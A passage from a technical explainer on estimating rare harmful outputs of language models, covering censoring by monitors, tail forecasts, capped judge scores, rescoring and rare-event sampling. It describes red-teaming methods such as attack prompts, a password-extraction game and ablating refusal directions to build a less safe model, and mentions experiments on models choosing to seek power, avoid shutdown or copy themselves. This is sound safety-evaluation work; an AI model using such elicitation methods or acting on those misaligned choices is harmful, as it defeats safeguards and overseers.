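That calculation assumes that the stopped runs would have continued like the others. More generally, among runs that look the same in the recorded data so far, the decision to stop must be unrelated to what would have happened next. Random limits and a single limit fixed in advance both satisfy this condition. A fixed limit leaves the estimates below it unbiased even if long runs are much more dangerous, but it provides no data above it.

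The condition fails when the stop depends on something about the run that the recorded data don't include. Suppose that instead of random limits, a monitor stops the 100 most suspicious-looking runs at 2,000 tokens, and 50 of them would have ended harmfully. The tester still sees 10 harmful endings among the other 100 and still estimates 4%. Without the monitor, 20 + 10 + 50 = 80 runs would have ended harmfully, or 8%.

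This error can arise in many ways in long agent runs. A time limit stops runs that wait for slow tools, and a harmful plan may need more of those tools than a harmless one. Crashes may be more common when an agent attempts something unusual. An operator may end a run that seems stuck, or allow extra time to one that seems close to its goal. Even a fixed token limit can change the result if the agent knows how many tokens remain and hurries. When Jiang and colleagues evaluate shorter limits from their recorded answers, they assume that the limit does not affect the text before it.

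The time-to-unsafe-sampling method has the same requirement. The tester can plan a different budget for each prompt, such as more attempts for prompts that seem safe. But apart from stopping at the first harmful response, the tester can't extend or shorten the sampling after looking at the responses, because the waiting time and the budget would then be related.

If the log records why each run stopped, the tester can often correct for the stopping. For example, the monitor could give each suspicious run a one-in-five chance of continuing in a sealed test environment. About 20 of the 100 suspicious runs would continue, and about 10 would end harmfully. Each of those 10 represents five runs, so the estimate is 50 harmful runs in the suspicious group and 8% overall. If no suspicious runs continued, the tester couldn't work out how many would have ended harmfully from the scores and token counts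 of the other runs.

If the same monitor will also run in deployment, the tester needs no correction, as with a content filter. The monitor's intervention then counts as one way a run can end rather than as censoring, and 30 in 1,000 runs, or 3%, end harmfully.

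## How well have tail forecasts predicted rare failures of language models?

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 new ones, and then measured the new prompts to check the forecast. Their forecasts extend the number of prompts, while the Beta-distribution forecasts extended the number of attempts on each prompt. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models in the experiments.

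### Why the tail might be a straight line

Elicitation probabilities are hard to extrapolate directly, because they span many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability θ to a score,

ψ = −log(−log θ).

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, and 99% becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line extended upwards never implies a probability above 1.

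According to extreme value theory, the highest of many scores, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β exceeds x with probability

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is close to zero, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε for small ε. The logarithm of the probability is therefore close to −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. If the maximum of a large batch of prompts has this tail, so do the individual prompts' scores, which means that ψ has an exponential tail, with ξ = 0.

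The line is log P(ψ > x) = ax + b, where a is negative. Setting the probability to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

x_n = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They apparently treat the i-th highest of m scores as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all prompts exceeds.

Suppose the fitted line gives one prompt in 100 an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 a probability of at least 10^−4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 attempts, although a tester who sampled each of the first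 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful outputs.

The case for the Gumbel type rests partly on an analogy. A language model's average error falls as a power of the computation used in training, and Jones and colleagues compare searching through more prompts to training for longer. This analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, and a tail with a different ξ would give a curve instead. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

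### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

The largest experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers divided the prompts into separate evaluation and deployment sets and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. To save computation, they calculated the probability of a fixed sentence that contained the answer, or of a keyword in it, instead of sampling outputs.

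They compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the ψ scores.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a rarely reached probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output, with one attempt per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

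The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts in the first row were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude.

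The paper claims its forecasts are accurate across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. The longest forecasts, from 100 prompts to tens of thousands, were rough. The average error in the highest probability was 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation prompts, compared with 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal baseline hardly improved with more prompts.

The test in the second row is the most similar to estimating a rate above a cap. The researchers set probability thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, each high enough that fewer than one prompt in m exceeded it, where m was the number of prompts in the evaluation set. They then forecast how many prompts would exceed each threshold. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error on the logarithmic scale, so much of the error came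 from which prompts happened to be in each set.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes that a fixed sentence is only a proxy for harmful output. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt 100 or 500 times, and counted the answers containing a keyword that suggested harmful output. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that it would not rise above the highest evaluation probability. When the highest probability was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast anticipated this 75% of the time. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, and a useless answer can also contain the keyword.

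### Forecasts of misaligned choices

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

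That average includes questions on which an evaluation prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On the other questions, where a developer would most need a forecast, the tail forecast's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 against the baseline's 0.18. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the baseline had the lower absolute error, 0.056 against the tail forecast's 0.073.

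A rough forecast can still help with a decision. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

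### Which way the errors went

The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time for dangerous instructions and 24% of the time for individual multiple-choice questions. The log-normal forecasts for dangerous instructions were too low 72% of the time. In the attack-prompt experiment, the straight-line method's overestimates grew the further it extrapolated.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the method tends to overestimate even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds the top score among 1,000, but on the logarithmic scale, the true fraction is smaller on average. The fitted line therefore rises too fast. If the deployment set is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected top score of a set 4.6 times the size of the deployment set. If it is 1,000 times the size, that factor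 is nearly ten. They derive two ways to remove this bias.

This bias is not a reliable safety margin, because a heavier tail or a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set can outweigh it. That apparently happened with the toxic user prompts, where the forecasts for all eleven models were too low. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source and did not test how the forecasts perform when what users ask changes.

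*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a separate test with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It estimates the harm probability of each paraphrase by importance sampling, which makes harmful outputs more frequent and then corrects for this. The estimates for a random 30% of the paraphrases gave a good prediction of the highest harm probability among the rest. This was an easier test, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

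### Training a model to be predictable

When forecasts are poor, a developer can also try changing the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part, used to make the forecast, and a large part that stands in for deployment. They then fine-tune the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in the large part.

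Their main language-model test is a password game. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, a password and an instruction never to reveal it. A prompt's risk is the probability that the model's next token is the password. The forecasts extrapolated from 44 prompts to 891. An optimiser had tuned about 0.3% of all prompts to extract the password, so the set of 44 usually contained none of these.

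Training the model for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, so the typical error shrank nearly eightfold. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecasts afterwards. The results were less one-sided for an agent that crosses a grid with traps. Training for predictability reduced its squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding the correction raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

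Training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can reduce the error by raising the scores of the prompts the forecast is based on. In a run with no safeguard and a single fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The main safeguard is an improving-only mask, which blocks any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score. An update that lowers one prompt's score can still raise another's, because all prompts share the same model weights. In the password game, though, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

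Such a large fall complicates the result, because squeezing the top scores together reduces the forecast error without making the tail straighter. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this squeezing in a harder version of the game, the masked training no longer showed a gain. A gentler version of the method keeps scores near their original values and limits the squeezing. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game and 3.2 on the toxic user prompts, and most of that gain survived the adjustment. But each of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

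Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. They trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

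The method needs exact scores for the large set during training. A developer whose judge can't give scores above 10 couldn't calculate the forecast error above 10, so they couldn't train the model to reduce it.

### What carries over to capped scores

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts because they could measure the elicitation probability of every deployment prompt, however high it was. When scores are capped, running more prompts doesn't check an estimate of the rate above the cap, because the scores of the worst new outputs are capped too.

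The straight-line method also needs a change before it can use capped data. The ten highest scores in the running example are all 10, and ten identical scores don't determine a line. The capped likelihood avoids this problem by using the 1,900 scores below the cap.

The running example needs only a short extrapolation in terms of rarity. If the exponential curve holds, going from 10 to 14 lowers the rate from one output in 1,000 to one in 20,000, a factor of 20. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by factors of 10 to 900. Their average error for the share of prompts above a threshold was 0.8 orders of magnitude, which would turn the estimate of 5 per 100,000 into a range of about 0.8 to 32 per 100,000. This range is only a rough guide. They fitted each line to ten scores, so sampling error was probably larger than it is with 1,900 scores, but their probabilities didn't depend on a judge's ability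 to rank severe outputs.

### Testing the method with an artificial cap

The tester can check the method, though not the estimate itself, by imposing a lower cap on scores that are still exact:

1. Choose an artificial cap and an artificial harm line, both within the range of the exact scores.
2. Replace every score above the artificial cap with the cap.
3. Fit the tail by the same rules as in the real analysis, and estimate the rate above the artificial harm line.
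4. Restore the original scores and count how many outputs are above that line.

In the running example, the tester could put the artificial cap at 8 and the harm line at 10. The line is then twice as far above the tail threshold of 6 as the cap is, just as 14 is twice as far above 6 as 10 is. Of the 2,000 outputs above 6, 447 (22%) are above 8. Under an exponential curve, the same share of those 447, or 100 outputs, should reach 10. The actual number is also 100, because the invented scores follow that curve.

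With real scores, the match would be less exact. If the tester also estimates ξ, sampling error alone would spread the estimate from about 70 to 145, so only a result outside that range would be evidence against the curve. Lowering the artificial cap to 7 would widen the range to about 35 to 275, and the test would then detect only very large errors.

One such test provides little evidence, so the tester should repeat it on several models or categories of prompt, with the caps and harm lines fixed in advance. Jones and colleagues set a good example by using separate evaluation and deployment sets and recording how often their estimates were too low. That frequency matters as much as the average error, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

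Data recorded exactly over a wider range, such as counts of leaked records or a classifier's internal scores, would allow a better test. The comparison of imputed public incomes with the Census Bureau's internal files came close to such a test, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for language models' severity scores.

Passing the test supports the curve only up to the highest exact score. In the earlier example, a second mechanism produces 49 outputs, all above 14. With an artificial cap at 8, the fitted curve predicts about 80 outputs at 10 or more, and the file contains 100. That difference is well within sampling error, so the method passes, but its estimate of 5 per 100,000 above 14 is about a tenth of the true rate. Someone would have to re-examine the 100 outputs that scored 10 to discover the second mechanism.

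## When is it better to measure again than to extrapolate?

Re-examining the 100 capped outputs in the running example takes 100 judgements. The judge needs a description of an output at severity 14 and only has to decide whether each capped output is worse. If 5 are worse, the rate is 5 per 100,000. The exact binomial interval is 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000, about as wide as the fitted tail's interval of 2 to 12, but it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. If a second mechanism had produced 49 outputs above 14, the judge would find them and the interval would be 36 to 65 per 100,000, whereas the fitted curve gave about 5.

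Unlike extrapolation, rescoring also doesn't require the steps above 10 to be comparable to those below it.

A developer who can tolerate 20 per 100,000 could accept the model if the judge found 11 or fewer such outputs, because the upper limit would then be below 20. If the judge found 30 or more, the lower limit would be above 20 and the developer could reject the model, which was never possible with the worst-case bounds. If the count was between 12 and 29, the tester would need to collect more outputs before the developer could decide.

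If the judge also gives each of the 100 outputs an exact severity, the tester can refit the tail without a cap. In the exponential case, this narrows the interval for the rate above 14 to about 3 to 9 per 100,000, but the interval again depends on the curve fitted to the tail.

Extrapolation is still useful when the harm line is so high that the sample probably contains no events. At a harm line of 20, the exponential curve gives a rate of 0.06 per 100,000. Rescoring would most likely find no events, which would leave an upper limit of 3 per 100,000, fifty times the curve's estimate. A tester who needs a lower figure has to rely on the curve or find a way to produce more extreme outputs.

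### Rescoring a random subset

A larger test may have too many capped records to read. If m of n outputs are capped and the tester rescores s of them at random and finds k above the harm line, the estimated rate is

p̂ = (m/n) × (k/s).

Its variance is approximately

p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (m/n)² × φ(1 − φ)/s × (1 − s/m), where φ = k/s.

The first term is the sampling error that would remain if the tester rescored every capped record. The second is the error added by rescoring only some of them.

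Suppose 10,000 of 10 million outputs are capped, and rescoring a random 1,000 of them shows that 50 are above 14. The estimate is 5 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 6.4. Rescoring all 10,000 would narrow the interval to 4.6 to 5.4, but the sample is precise enough for most decisions and takes a tenth of the work.

The formula counts only events that the first judge scored at the cap. To look for events with lower scores, the tester can sample those records and weight each event found by the number of records it represents. In the running example, if a random 190 of the 1,900 records scoring between 6 and 10 contained one event, that event would count as 10 and raise the estimate from 5 to 15 per 100,000. Events are harder to rule out among the 98,000 records scoring 6 or less. Even if a random 980 of them contained no events, the upper limit for the whole group would be about 300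 events.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a more general estimator, for a large set of outputs with a judge's labels and a smaller set that people have labelled as well:

θ̂ = average of μ̂(judge's label) over the large set + average of [human label − μ̂(judge's label)] over the smaller set.

Here μ̂ is the predicted human label for an output with a given label from the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula for averages in general. The formula helps little with very rare events if people label a plain random sample, because 1,000 random outputs have only a 5% chance of including an event that occurs 5 times per 100,000. The tester has to oversample the capped records and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

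### What to keep for rescoring

The tester can rescore outputs only if the pipeline saved them, along with their prompts and any actions an agent took. Otherwise, the tester would have to generate roughly 100,000 more outputs to get 100 capped ones. The text of 100,000 outputs of ordinary length takes up less than a gigabyte, so saving space is rarely a good reason to delete it, though access to the worst outputs may need to be restricted.

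If the judge is a classifier, the pipeline should also keep its raw logits, which can separate outputs whose probabilities all round to 1.00.

If several judges score each output, the file should contain every judge's score as well as the average. With a cap of 10, scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 6 average 9.2, which looks like an exact score below the cap. But four of the five scores are capped, so the true average could be much higher. A tester who has only the averages can't tell which ones include capped scores.

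### Judge error when events are rare

A judge's mistakes matter more as events become rarer. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate that the tester observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, a judge with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags about 100 of every 100,000 outputs, or 20 for each real event. With perfect sensitivity, the observed rate would be about 105 per 100,000.

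Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p̂ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a rule for choosing which outputs to label when measuring the judge's accuracy.

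If the tester uses a specificity of exactly 99.9%, the correction turns 105 back into 5 per 100,000. Using 99.91% triples the estimate to 15, and using 99.89% makes it −5. Measuring the specificity precisely enough is impractical, because reducing its standard error to 2.5 per 100,000, half the true rate, would take about 1.6 million harmless outputs with reliable labels, 16 times the size of the whole test.

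Actual calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. GPT-5.4 was right about 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. The exact confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for common events, but it is far too wide for an event with a rate of 0.005%.

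Rescoring the capped records avoids most of this problem, because about 5 of the 100 are real events. Among the other 95, a second judge with 99.9% specificity would raise about 0.1 false alarms on average, while a judge with 95% specificity would raise about 5, doubling the count. The second judge's specificity may be lower on these outputs than on ordinary ones, since they are all severe and some will be close to a 14. But 100 outputs are few enough for several people to read each one.

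Missed events are harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that handle transactions in conversation. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. If there are no false alarms, correcting an observed rate of zero for missed events still gives zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The paper concludes that a 0% rate can't put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

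If the judge's sensitivity is known, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the event rate. For example, if the judge flags 20% of real events and flags none of 100,000 outputs, the upper limit is 15 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 for a judge that catches every event. But people have to label real events to measure that sensitivity, and the tester may have very few.

A correction can also fail when the tester measures the judge's accuracy on one model and applies it to another. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99.9% on the first model's outputs, but the second model's harmless outputs cause false alarms twice as often. The second model's corrected rate would then be 105 per 100,000, even if its true rate is 5 per 100,000.

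Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in judgements of whether answers to benchmark questions were correct. He summarises a judge's accuracy by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, J for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Using one calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. In some of his simulations, correcting with a shared calibration was worse than not correcting.

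Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a corrected estimate. For rare events, a high J isn't enough. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a J of 0.899, but most of its alarms would be false if the event occurred in 5 of every 100,000 cases.

### Methods that produce more rare events

When a sample contains too few events, the tester can sample differently and correct the estimate for the change. Five recent methods either do this or search for rare events in another way.

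| Method | Access the tester needs | Reported saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from a less safe model | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Simulation through rising severity levels | Prompts and responses only | No factor given |
| Extrapolation along a path between two models | Next-token scores from both models | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for sorting prompts |
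| Low-probability estimation | Gradients or internal activations | No factor given |
| Search of the output tree | Token probabilities and internal activations | No factor given |

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. It then weights each output by how likely the tested model was to write it, relative to the second model. For k outputs to one prompt, the estimated harm probability is

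θ̂ = (1/k) Σ [P_tested(xᵢ)/P_unsafe(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model's harm probability is one in 10,000 and the unsafe model's is 20%. Out of 1,000 samples from the unsafe model, about 200 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 samples from the tested model, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no harmful outputs.

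*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes the unsafe model by altering the tested model's internal activations. For harmful requests, it partly removes the direction in which average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, which makes refusals less frequent. The weights can vary enormously over a long output. This variation can be limited by having the unsafe model write only the first tokens, because the weights stop changing once the tested model takes over.

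The researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful output in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, and some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12.

The method's main weakness is that the unsafe model may fail differently from the tested one. Suppose the tested model's harmful answers are usually disguised as fiction, while the unsafe model almost always answers directly. A typical sample from the unsafe model would contain no disguised answers, so the estimate would be too low. The estimate is still right on average, because a disguised answer would occasionally appear and get a huge weight, but a tester who runs the method once would probably not see one.

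The method is efficient enough for studying how wording changes the risk. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one paraphrase of a request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.15%. Ordinary sampling also supports the finding that wording affects risk. With 100 samples per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of their highest-risk paraphrases.

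The same estimates can be used to forecast the worst of n new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If one in 1,000 evaluated prompts has a harm probability above 10%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 new prompts does too. Unlike the straight-line forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the highest evaluated probability. For any τ above that, F(τ), the fraction of evaluated prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, is 1, so the forecast is zero however many new prompts there are.

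### Climbing through severity levels

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare events in steps. Their method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It makes small random changes to those prompts until it has 900 more whose responses are at least as severe as the cutoff, and then repeats the process with a higher cutoff. Each completed step represents a tenfold fall in probability, so the estimate is

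p̂ = 0.1^(m − 1) × n_F/N,

where m − 1 is the number of completed steps and n_F is the number of events among the N prompts at the last level.

One test estimated how often Qwen3-14B produces a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The cutoff rose from 440 tokens to 645, and about 331 of the 1,000 prompts at the last level produced such a response. After 2,800 responses, the estimated probability was 0.01 × 0.331, or 0.33%. The rarest event in the main results for commercial models was with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its estimated probability was 0.023% after 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would be expected to find about one such event in the same number of responses.

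The abstract mentions results with as few as 200 evaluations, but those results were for events with a probability of at least 10%, which the researchers estimated by plain sampling. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimates were within the 95% intervals. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

The main weakness is the choice of prompts. RareTrap converts random numbers into short token strings using a small surrogate model's vocabulary, and most of the strings look like gibberish. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions rather than as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

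### Extrapolating between two models

A tester with a safe and an unsafe version of a model can also sample from mixtures of the two. At each token, the mixture's scores are

α × safe model's scores + (1 − α) × unsafe model's scores,

where α = 1 is the safe model. The tester measures the rate of harmful answers at values of α where they are fairly common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches one in 100,000 at α = 1.

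An experiment with Qwen 3 4B tested methods for predicting which harmful requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, after it had refused each of them 100 times in a row. Extrapolation sorted the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts, and better than importance sampling. But a method that sorts requests well can still give inaccurate rates.

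The main weakness is that the straight line is an empirical pattern observed in one pair of models. As with a fitted severity tail, the tester can check the line only where events are common. If the safe model's rare failures differ in kind from the unsafe model's, this method has the same problem as importance sampling.

### Rare tokens and branches of the output tree

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) tests several estimators on events that plain sampling almost never finds. The event was a model's top choice for the next token being one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Plain sampling would need about 15,000 times as many runs to produce a one-in-a-billion event once on average.

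Two of the estimators use importance sampling, but they change the distribution of prompts instead of outputs:

p̂ = average of [P_original(x)/P_new(x)] × 1[the model chooses the target token],

for prompts x from the new distribution. One makes individual tokens more likely if they raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk towards prompts with high target scores, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat the methods that extrapolate from internal activity.

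ARC still favours research on extrapolation, because a search for harmful prompts can be hopeless even when their probability is easy to calculate. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. The experiments' main weakness is their simplicity, since the models had only one to four layers, the prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens, and a filter could easily block a single harmful token.

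*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* calculates a lower limit on the harm probability instead of an estimate. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of each partial answer is the product of its token probabilities. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities:

p ≥ Σ P(harmful branches found).

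If the judge is right about these branches, the lower bound holds with certainty, because any branches the search misses could only raise the total. A direction in the model's internal activity guides the search. If that direction is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still valid.

For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower limit of about four in 10 million on the probability of the output. Plain sampling with the same budget, enough for about 70 short answers, gave a range of 0 to 5.2%. In another experiment, the lower limit was as small as 4 × 10^−34. A limit that small shows that the model can produce the output but gives almost no information about how often it does.

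The method can't show that a model is safe, because it never gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. It also assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Three of the four experiments used a keyword list to identify harmful answers, which satisfies this assumption but would also flag a refusal that mentioned a listed word.

### Why these methods don't remove a cap

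All five methods need a judge that can recognise the event. Importance sampling could give the tester in the running example 10,000 capped outputs instead of 100, but all of them would still have a recorded score of 10.

The published experiments avoid this problem by using events that their measurements can detect. In the importance-sampling tests on harmful requests, the judge's maximum score was 1, and any score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For long responses, RareTrap stopped generation at 20,003 tokens, just above its usual event threshold of 20,000. If it had stopped at 10,000, the method could have raised its cutoff to 10,000, but every response at that length would have been tied. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate and that their current method doesn't correct for them.

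If the new judge can recognise a 14, the tester can combine rescoring with one of these methods. Estimating a rate of 5 per 100,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 100 events. Plain sampling would need 2 million outputs to produce that many, and about 2,000 of those outputs would be capped and need rescoring. If the method reduced the number of samples tenfold, as in the published tests, 200,000 would be enough. The new judge would have to score the samples as the tester collected them, because the old scores stop at 10 and can't be used to guide the search beyond that.
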